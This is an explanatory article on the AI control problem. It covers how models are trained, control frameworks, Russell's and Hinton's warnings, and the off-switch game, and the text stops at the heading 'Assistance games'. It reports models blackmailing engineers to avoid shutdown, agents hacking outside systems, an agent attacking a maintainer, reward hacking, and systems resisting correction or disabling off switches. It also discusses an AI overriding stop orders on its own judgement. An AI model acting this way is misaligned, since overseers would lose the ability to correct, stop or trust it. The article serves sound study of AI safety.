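# The argument that advanced AI systems cannot yet be reliably controlled

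## How advanced AI systems are trained and what controlling them means

The AI control problem is how to ensure that people can keep directing, correcting and switching off AI systems as those systems become more capable. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) trace the worry back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers hold that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable system will stay under human control. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook and wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about this problem. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University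 of Toronto, helped develop the neural networks that today's AI is built on, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work.

The argument is about assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will behave within stated limits. Someone can accept it without believing that control is impossible or that people have already lost it. Engineers routinely provide this confidence for lifts and aircraft, but doing so for AI systems is harder, largely because of how companies build them.

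### How a company makes a model

A large AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A leading model may have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Text enters the network as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the model's output. The weights are random at first, so the output is gibberish, and training adjusts them until the output is good.

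The biggest stage is usually pre-training, which for a language model mostly means predicting text. The training software takes a passage from a huge collection, much of it from the internet, and has the network assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. A network that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the penalty, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Developers repeat this for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of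 the science by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of colleagues. A network that has learned some chemistry can more easily predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so a great deal of such knowledge ends up in the weights without anyone putting it there by hand.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce five more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

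The score can come from human judgement. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers typically train another model to predict those choices, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. For mathematics and programming, software can score answers instead, by comparing them with known solutions or running code against tests. Either way, the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can learn to score well without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking.

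Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. An inspector can find the circuit or piece of code that stops a lift from moving with its doors open, but there is no equivalent line of code behind a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal comes from billions of weights, which training adjusted until refusals scored better than compliance on the examples the developers tried. Developers who dislike some behaviour can change the examples, the reward or the written instructions that accompany each request, or put a separate filter around the model. They then have to test it again to find out how it now behaves, and they can test only the situations they think of.

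### From model to agent

On its own, a model turns text into more text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions. Developers build one by surrounding a model with ordinary software, called "scaffolding", that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. If a user asks why a program crashed, for example, the model writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to long tasks like this, so reward shapes whole courses of action as well as single answers. Control matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can delete a database before anybody has read the command, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows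 it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the time a person needs to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from these measurements that the best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

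Models lag behind on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This fits how companies train models, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. Everyday work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

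### Control, alignment and containment

Control is people's ability to set what a system does, and to correct or stop it when they choose. Alignment means that a system's own aims match what its developers or users want. Containment means keeping a system from acting outside a set boundary, whatever its aims. A system can have some of these properties without the others, though they are easy to treat as one because a well-run system has all three.

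A lift has no aims, so alignment does not apply to it. Its buttons set where it goes, its emergency stop halts it, and the shaft contains it. A guard dog has aims, and good training brings them closer to the owner's. A fence contains the dog whether it is loyal or vicious. Control is a separate matter, and depends on whether the dog lets go of the postman when the owner calls it off. A dog may fail to let go because it is devoted to its owner.

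An AI system that manages a hospital's drug supply could fail in the same way, even if its aims were exactly what the hospital would want. It could ignore a staff order to stop because stopping would harm patients. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a case of this type in its catalogue of failures, in which an AI that understands the objectives better than its operators do disregards a command that would have created a hazard. The hospital's system might be right to disobey on that occasion, but the staff would have no control over it and no remedy if it were wrong the next time.

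An AI system can be badly misaligned but well contained. For example, a system with harmful aims might run in a secure sandbox, a closed computing environment for training or testing, with no network connection and operators who can cut the power at any time. The operators have an important part of control because they can stop the system, but they cannot rely on it to do what they ask. They are also safe only while the sandbox remains secure and they are careful with the system's output. That caution can conflict with the usual reason for building such a system, which is to act on what it produces.

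A company's board cannot direct every decision of thousands of employees who each have their own aims. Instead, it appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets pay and reads the accounts, and this mostly works. But if the accounts are false, the board doesn't know that it should use its power to dismiss the chief executive, even though it still has that power.

### Control as a feedback loop

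Safety engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries use two related tools to analyse control across whole organisations. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a technique for finding such failures before they cause accidents. Barrett and colleagues apply both to AI.

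The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, such as the staff who run an AI service, decides what should happen. An actuator carries out the decision through new instructions for the model, a tighter filter, a replacement model or an emergency shutdown. The controlled process is the system that contains the AI, and the controller observes it through sensors such as monitoring software. Controllers act on their own mental picture of the process, which may be outdated or wrong. In higher loops, managers control the staff and regulators control the managers.

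In this view, an off switch is one actuator, and a working switch can still fail to give control. The staff may be unwilling to press it because the company depends on the system. They may press it too late because the system acts faster than they can follow. They may also misunderstand what training produced. In one of the paper's scenarios, the staff believe that training optimised the model for a goal X, but the reward measured a slightly different goal X′, and none of the tests could distinguish the two. A system with its own aims might also falsify the feedback, or treat a genuine order as the work of an impostor. Barrett and colleagues worked through only a simple loop with a human controller, and they leave open whether the method would cover superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task.

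Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied related methods to an entire AI company, a generic one reconstructed from public documents. They assumed that it had sandboxes for at least some agents, automated monitoring, access limits and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong. The published material identified who could widen a model's deployment, but not who could narrow it or order a pause. Monitoring ran with a 30-minute delay, which may be far too slow for agents that act in seconds. The researchers could examine only what companies publish, so the companies may well have filled these gaps internally, but outsiders cannot currently check.

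### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are within plausible reach but would not come about by themselves, and then reliably bring them about, or "set and get goals" for short. This rules out faster-than-light travel, which nobody can attain, winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably, and making the sun rise, which happens anyway.

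One account of control separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. A person decides that an office should be at 20°C, and a thermostat and a heater get it there. To have control, the person must be able to set the goal and change it later. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to handle what happens in its environment, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the overall one closely enough. A delivery company, for example, needs drivers who intend to arrive on time, and it influences them through routes and bonuses rather than by controlling the vehicles directly. It doesn't need to control their unrelated goals,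 such as learning the guitar.

The last two requirements are in tension. Drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises, but they can also more easily pursue something other than the company's interests. Operators face the same trade-off with AI agents, because each extra permission that makes an agent more useful also increases what it can do wrong.

Chin and colleagues define control using a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" when system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which the answer is yes. Someone can therefore control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling every sheep. They also argue that nobody ever has absolute control of anything. This seems right, and it means that demanding absolute control from AI developers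 would be unfair.

The definition is too broad for the dispute about Russell and Hinton because it includes cases where people lose control without any machine gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. That would be a serious harm, but every AI system involved might still obey an order to stop. The warning that nobody can guarantee control over highly capable systems is mainly about cases where such an order would fail.

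### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control here mainly means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the possibilities that AI systems actively undermine control measures, that people passively cede control, and that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

Writers disagree more about how severe and lasting a loss of control has to be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The difference between "costly" and "impossible" matters to anyone planning a response, because control that is costly to regain can still be recovered. Carlucci and colleagues emphasise time. They consider people inside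 an AI company to have lost control once they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes its AI systems make soon enough to prevent serious harm. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 uses a looser definition. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction or operating beyond its intended scope.

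Suppose an agent ignores an instruction and enters a system without permission, and its operators shut it down ten minutes later. This is a loss of control under the Senate bill's wording but falls far short of one under the Safety Report's. People often use the phrase for such incidents even when the operators quickly regained control, so readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether anyone was ever unable to stop the system.

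## What Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton have said

Russell and Hinton have talked about control for years, to senators, journalists and conference audiences, and the strength of their claims varies with the occasion. Sometimes they say that nobody can yet vouch for these systems, but at other times they sound as if people were already losing control of them. The exact wording and date of each statement therefore matter.

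### Russell from 2019 to early 2026

*Human Compatible* is subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control*, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's speaker profile, *Stuart Russell*. It criticizes the usual approach in AI research, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it achieves it. Russell argues that this approach becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot write down everything they care about. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. In January 2026 he admitted to an audience in Munich that his own 1994 textbook had missed the problem, according to The New World's column *Germansplaining*. Russell has treated control as a problem that might have a solution since at least 2019. *Human Compatible* proposes the "assistance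 game", in which a machine serves people's preferences while uncertain what they are.

Stuart Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, and drew on that testimony for a Senate forum on December 6. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He attributed the danger, which he said could include human extinction, to "our current lack of understanding of how to control AGI systems". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. Russell considered consciousness a distraction. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to be conscious to beat a person, because it wins by playing better.

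He also called large language models black boxes, because anyone with access can look at the numbers inside but the numbers are largely impossible to understand. He therefore wanted developers to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. "Safe" is too vague a requirement for a system with so many uses, so he suggested starting with proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He described such proofs as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

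In 2023 Russell called for ensuring "with absolute certainty" that AGI systems remain safe, a standard that nobody can meet even for aircraft. In Munich he proposed a less strict one. A developer should show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold, much as society accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown. For extinction he suggested one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives of AI companies put the risk from AI closer to one in ten, which he said was too high by a factor of ten million.

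The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is rough. Suppose the asteroid figure is annual, as the meltdown figure is, and the executives mean a total over, say, twenty years. Their one in ten is then about one in 190 per year, and the factor falls to roughly half a million, which is still enormous. The executives' figure is also a guess. The threshold is the more defensible demand, since a developer could in principle meet it.

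In Munich, he also gave his bluntest version of the warning: "We do not know how to control these systems". He said the companies "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work", because developers grow them through training instead of designing them.

In New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026). One risk he named was "AI systems themselves taking control", with human civilisation as collateral damage (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026). He believes the chief executives of the main companies would like to stop racing, but that investors would dismiss any who stopped alone.

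That month Russell made his strongest claim, at a summit hosted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV: "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control" (NDTV, *We Are Losing Control*). He also said there that one chief executive had told him a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. NDTV's *“Chernobyl-Scale Disaster” Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* does not name the executive, so nobody else can check this. The title of a conversation on February 21, Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), is milder because "until" leaves open that somebody might find out how.

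### The two transitions

Russell distinguished between two turning points on a podcast in the summer of 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that neither is sharp. Gardels quotes him at length in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*.

He calls one of them the loss-of-control transition. It comes when a system is so capable that it will achieve its objectives even if they conflict with what people want. After that, he said, "we no longer have a say in what happens". A system could reach this point without being hostile.

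The other transition comes earlier, when the time left before systems reach the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time researchers still need to learn how to control such systems. If systems of that level are six years away and a solution is ten years away, the world has already passed this earlier transition, even though every existing system still stops when told to.

Russell said that this point is "much more difficult to perceive", which is surely true. Nobody knows either number, and *T*<sub>S</sub> is especially hard to estimate because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made. His evidence that the point has passed is that most of the people he talks to think so, which is their opinion rather than a measurement.

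The definition also implies that people can reverse the earlier transition. A halt to development would lengthen *T*<sub>L</sub>, and a large research effort might shorten *T*<sub>S</sub>. So someone can believe the world has passed this point and still consistently press for regulation, as Russell does. In the same conversation, he said that if researchers work out how to build in safety from the beginning, people might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish with such systems".

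Gardels writes in both the title and the text that the world is already in the loss-of-control transition, and attributes this view to Russell. Russell's quoted words support only a much weaker claim. He spoke of the period "before that loss-of-control transition happens", and reported that the world had passed the earlier point, when time runs short.

He added that people inside the companies tell him they do not know how to solve the problem and are "not really even working on it", because they must get the next model out before their competitors do. The first claim is consistent with the companies' own warnings. The claim that they are not working on it is hard to take literally, since several of these companies employ alignment teams that regularly publish research, but he may well be right that the problem gets far less effort than new models do.

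Russell returned to New Delhi in November 2026 for the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, where he said that AI systems which learn from people are picking up the human survival instinct. That instinct would give the systems a reason to act first if people posed a general threat to them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), published on November 26, the newspaper gives its own verdict that his warning was borne out by agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had "already crossed the line".

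### Hinton from 2023 to 2026

Hinton left Google in 2023. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) gives the usual account, that he then began a campaign to warn the world. He gave Zhao (2025) a less dramatic account in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and that he timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on May 1. He regarded the misuse of AI by bad actors as more urgent, but he thought people understood less well that an AI smarter than them "may not need us at all and may just take over".

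In October 2023, Hinton told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI could learn to manipulate people into not switching it off (Hogg, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, 2023). That would be another way people could fail to control an AI even though its off switch works.

In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, Hinton said that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown, and he compared today's AI to a "cute tiger cub" (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). In June 2026 he was still saying that AI systems, which he described as new beings, would soon be much smarter than people (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 2026).

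Hinton discussed control at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026, just after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. He expected to see "more and more ability to escape control" as models become smarter, and did not believe that people could keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". He also said that people might still manage to make AI systems care about them, "because we're still in control". *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports all of this, along with Hinton's concession that nobody "really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who runs World Labs, was on a panel with him and objected to "doomerism", though she disliked utopian talk as well.

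On September 16 Hinton and other experts briefed US senators behind closed doors, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. A week later he explained his reasoning at greater length to *The Atlantic*, as Ma recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). If someone told an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, he said, a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that the person wanted a better world for people to live in.

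More intelligence therefore helps in this example, but Hinton didn't find that reassuring. He said that today's systems are not mainly concerned with human well-being: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." They may also work out goals of their own, such as staying in operation so that they can finish the task. He thought that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

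In another interview, published by the *Guardian* on October 13, Hinton said that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk, not predicting a particular outcome, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He thinks AI probably won't wipe out humanity, putting the chance at 10% to 20%, but he worries about it because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

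### The documents they signed

Russell and Hinton both signed the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued on May 30, 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short so that people with different worries could sign it. It doesn't mention control, and someone worried only about terrorists using AI to make a virus could sign it.

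*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, lists Russell and Hinton among its many authors. The University of Oxford's press release for it, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, warns that AI "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges". It raises the possibility that AI systems could pursue undesirable goals by winning people's trust, acquiring resources and influencing decision-makers, and that they could copy themselves across servers around the world to avoid human intervention.

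In 2025 both men signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Such a condition makes sense only if the people who set it think it could be met, or at least don't rule that out.

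Hinton also signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which 420 scientists published on October 13. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists him among the Canadian signatories. The letter responds to that summer's hacking incidents and is mostly about containment. It recommends that developers initially keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet, and that an international body set standards and record failures.

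The signatories describe disconnection as a way to get "high-assurance containment", so they think strong assurance about one property is available now, in exchange for a less useful system. They are less confident about models with internet access, citing "our currently limited ability to predict" that a model's actions will not cause a security failure. They also accept that the incidents can be seen as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign but has expressed a similar view, saying that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

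All four texts are more cautious than the interviews, as one would expect of documents that many people had to agree on. This makes them a better guide to the views Russell and Hinton share with other researchers.

### Three different claims

These statements contain at least three claims, which differ a lot in strength. The weakest is that nobody knows how to ensure control of highly capable systems. Russell said this to the Senate in 2023 and again in Munich, and the 2025 call for a prohibition is based on it. Hinton usually says it less directly, but he clearly agrees. Both men have made the claim consistently, on formal occasions and in interviews.

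A much stronger claim is that control is impossible. In the Senate statement, Russell said that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, thought the problem insoluble. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people "should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell himself said in February 2026 that "we do not yet have an answer to his question", according to NDTV, which leaves open whether control is possible. In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, ran a headline in which Russell said that alignment might be impossible. Even if the headline is taken at face value, saying that alignment might be impossible is weaker than saying that it is, and alignment isn't the same thing as control.

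Hinton comes closer. He told Zhao that only other advanced AI systems could realistically restrain a rogue one, and he hopes to give AI "maternal instincts" towards people instead of keeping people in charge. If that worked, people would be safe without being in control, much as a baby is. So he seems to doubt that people could control a superintelligence by themselves, but also seems to think things might still go well. In Las Vegas, however, he ruled out only one way of keeping control, which was to outthink the system.

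Russell and Hinton differ, at least in tone, on the claim that people are already losing control. Russell said in February 2026 that this seemed to be happening. In August, after the summer's incidents, Hinton said that "we're still in control".

Russell's evidence in February was fairly thin. His main example was an AI agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking his motives. Russell said no human had told it to do this. He also mentioned emails he receives from AI systems that claim to be conscious, and a website where AI agents complained to one another that humans were watching them.

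None of these examples shows a system that people tried and failed to stop. Whoever was running the agent that attacked a stranger's reputation unprompted did fail to control it, but Shambaugh could still reject the code, and NDTV reports that the account took the post down after other developers objected. The emails and the complaints are even weaker evidence, because models that learned from human writing will produce text about consciousness and surveillance whether or not it reflects anything in the model.

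### The argument in four premises

Neither man sets out the reasoning as a list, but their statements fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. People cannot fully specify the objectives that they want a system to pursue.
2. Sufficiently capable systems gain reasons to resist correction.
3. People cannot rely on outthinking systems that are more intelligent than they are.
4. No existing test, inspection or proof shows that a given highly capable system is free of this danger.

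Russell's standard illustration of incomplete objectives is an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives the whole population tumours so that it can run more trials at once. Hinton's carbon dioxide example makes this look a little dated, because a smart enough system would know that nobody wanted that. But a system that knows what people want may not pursue it, because what it pursues depends on its training. Russell told the Senate that language models are a worse case than Midas, because developers trained them to imitate people and they may have absorbed human goals that nobody chose or can identify. The premise thus covers both systems given the wrong objective and systems whose objective nobody wrote down.

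Russell has also given two explanations for why a system would resist correction. In 2023 he described resistance as strategic, because a system pursuing almost any objective can do better if it prevents interference, gathers resources and, if necessary, deceives people. In November 2026 he described it as a survival instinct that systems pick up from human examples. Developers might reduce a learned instinct by changing the training data, but strategic resistance should appear even in a system not trained on human writing, and should get worse as systems become better at planning.

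The argument needs the premise about outthinking because resistance that always fails is harmless. Hinton pointed out in Las Vegas that in cyberattacks, an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The same applies to guarding a system that keeps looking for a way out. Russell's comparison with chess is open to an obvious objection, since a person who loses every game to a chess program can still unplug the computer. The premise therefore supports the argument only if the system's advantage extends beyond its task to the people and machinery that could stop it, which is why both men emphasize manipulation and hacking.

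The fourth premise alone implies that nobody has assured control. If nobody can show that a system will remain correctable, nobody has justified confidence that it will, even if the system is in fact perfectly docile. But this alone is little reason to worry. Nobody has proved that a phone app will never freeze, and that hardly matters because a frozen app does not try to stop its owner from restarting the phone.

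The other premises explain why the missing assurance matters more for a highly capable AI. If its objectives were complete, it would do what people wanted even if nobody could correct it. If it had no reason to resist correction, its developers could fix a wrong objective. If people could reliably outthink it, they would catch its attempts to resist.

Critics can weaken the worry by attacking any one of these three premises, but to meet a standard like Russell's they would have to show that it is very improbable, not just doubtful. If someone gives each premise an even chance of being true of some future system, and treats the three as independent, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. If they give each a one in a hundred chance, the result is one in a million, which matches the accepted annual risk of a meltdown. These probabilities are invented, and assuming independence favors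 the critics, since greater capability makes a system more likely both to resist and to succeed.

The argument doesn't establish the stronger claims that control is impossible or that people are already losing it. The first would require strengthening the fourth premise to say that no test, inspection or proof could ever be enough, which is a claim about the limits of science or mathematics and would need a different kind of support. The second would require evidence about particular systems and what happened when people tried to stop them.

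## Wrong objectives and the off switch

Russell's criticism of what he calls the "standard model" of AI is that people cannot fully specify objectives. In this model, a machine optimises a fixed objective that somebody gave it. For example, a programmer defines checkmate and an algorithm pursues it, as Russell told the Senate, or a driver types in a destination and a navigation app finds a route.

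The standard model works well in chess because checkmate is all that a player needs from the game. Few objectives outside games are this complete. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but he did not make an exception for food.

### Why leaving out one thing can do great harm

An objective that leaves out just one thing people value can make the results much worse. Using up whatever was left out doesn't lower the machine's score on its objective, so a capable machine will keep using it up as long as doing so raises the score even slightly.

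Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river. Its objective counts only the harvest, which grows as the square root of the water the farm receives. The hundredth unit raises the harvest from √99 to √100, a gain of about 0.05. Because the objective gives no value to water in the river, the machine sends even that unit to the farm, and the river runs dry. If people value river water by the same square-root rule, leaving that unit in the river would have been worth 1 to them, about twenty times the farm's gain. An even split would have given them a total value of about 14.1, compared with 10 from the machine's choice.

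The river suffers only because it competes with the farm for water. Things that don't compete with the objective can survive being left out of it. The machine also has to be strong enough to do the damage. With a pump that can move only 60 units, the same faulty objective gives a total value of about 14.07, which is almost perfect, and nobody would notice the fault until they bought a bigger pump. This part of Russell's argument should worry engineers most, because a good record with a weak system is little evidence of how the same objective will perform in a strong one.

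Adding the river to the objective, or forbidding the machine to take more than 60 units, would protect the river, but the objective might still omit the fish or a village downstream. Critics can fairly answer that people work from incomplete instructions all the time. A gardener's contract doesn't forbid burning down the house, but the gardener already knows that the employer would object. The premise is strongest for machines that lack such background knowledge or aren't guided by it.

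Russell's real-world example is the recommender system that chooses posts for people on social media. Companies set it to maximise clicks or engagement, and he says it learned to manipulate people, gradually changing their preferences until they became more predictable consumers of content. He gives no measurements in his statement, and researchers dispute how large the effect is. But the mechanism is plausible, because nothing in such an objective penalises changing the user.

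*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) pairs the Midas story with that of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to fetch water and then cannot stop them. His instruction is harmless for the first few buckets but causes a flood because he cannot call it off. A wrong objective is therefore much less dangerous in a machine that lets people stop it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small mathematical model to work out when a machine would leave its off switch alone. Russell is one of the authors. A robot is considering one action, which would be worth *U* to a person. The robot has beliefs about *U* but doesn't know it, and its designers have made it maximise the person's utility instead of a score of its own. It has three options:

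- It can act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. A rational person permits the action only if *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Suppose the robot believes that *U* is +50 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, although nobody programmed it to be obedient, because the person's decision carries information about *U* and free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. If the person is rational, deferring is strictly best whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or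 negative.

A robot built on the standard model has no such reason. It takes its objective as given, so a press of the switch gives it no information about whether the action was a good idea. To the robot, the press is just bad luck. If presses came at random half the time, deferring in the example would be worth only 5, while acting would still be worth 10.

People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 50 − 0.4 × *e* × 50, which simplifies to 30 − 50*e*. That beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain *U* is +50 gets 50 either by acting or by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person can make mistakes, it does worse by deferring than by acting.

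The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's probability that the action is bad because the good and bad results are equally large here. In such cases, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will overrule anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. This kind of deference therefore weakens as the robot learns, which is a problem for a safety measure meant for very knowledgeable machines.

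Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is worth +50, and the person it could consult errs one time in fifty. If the bad outcome is worth −50, acting has an expected value of 49 and deferring 48.5, so the robot acts. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, acting has an expected value of 39.5 and deferring about 48.3, so the robot asks. A robot that takes the possibility of disaster seriously will therefore consult even a fallible person, but it must assign disaster some probability to begin with.

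Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that a robot should always defer. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, they say, should not show the child a big red off switch. They model people who make more mistakes when less is at stake, and assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to defer is then

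Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how much more likely the person is to permit the action as it gets slightly better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot defers more when it is more uncertain and when the person's decisions better track what is good for her. It defers less as its best guess becomes more strongly positive or negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

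Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very unsure of itself, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have settled alone. This loses value, and in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects more generally that technical solutions to shutdown impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

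The model also covers only one decision, and in it the switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. The paper notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use them to learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### Assistance games

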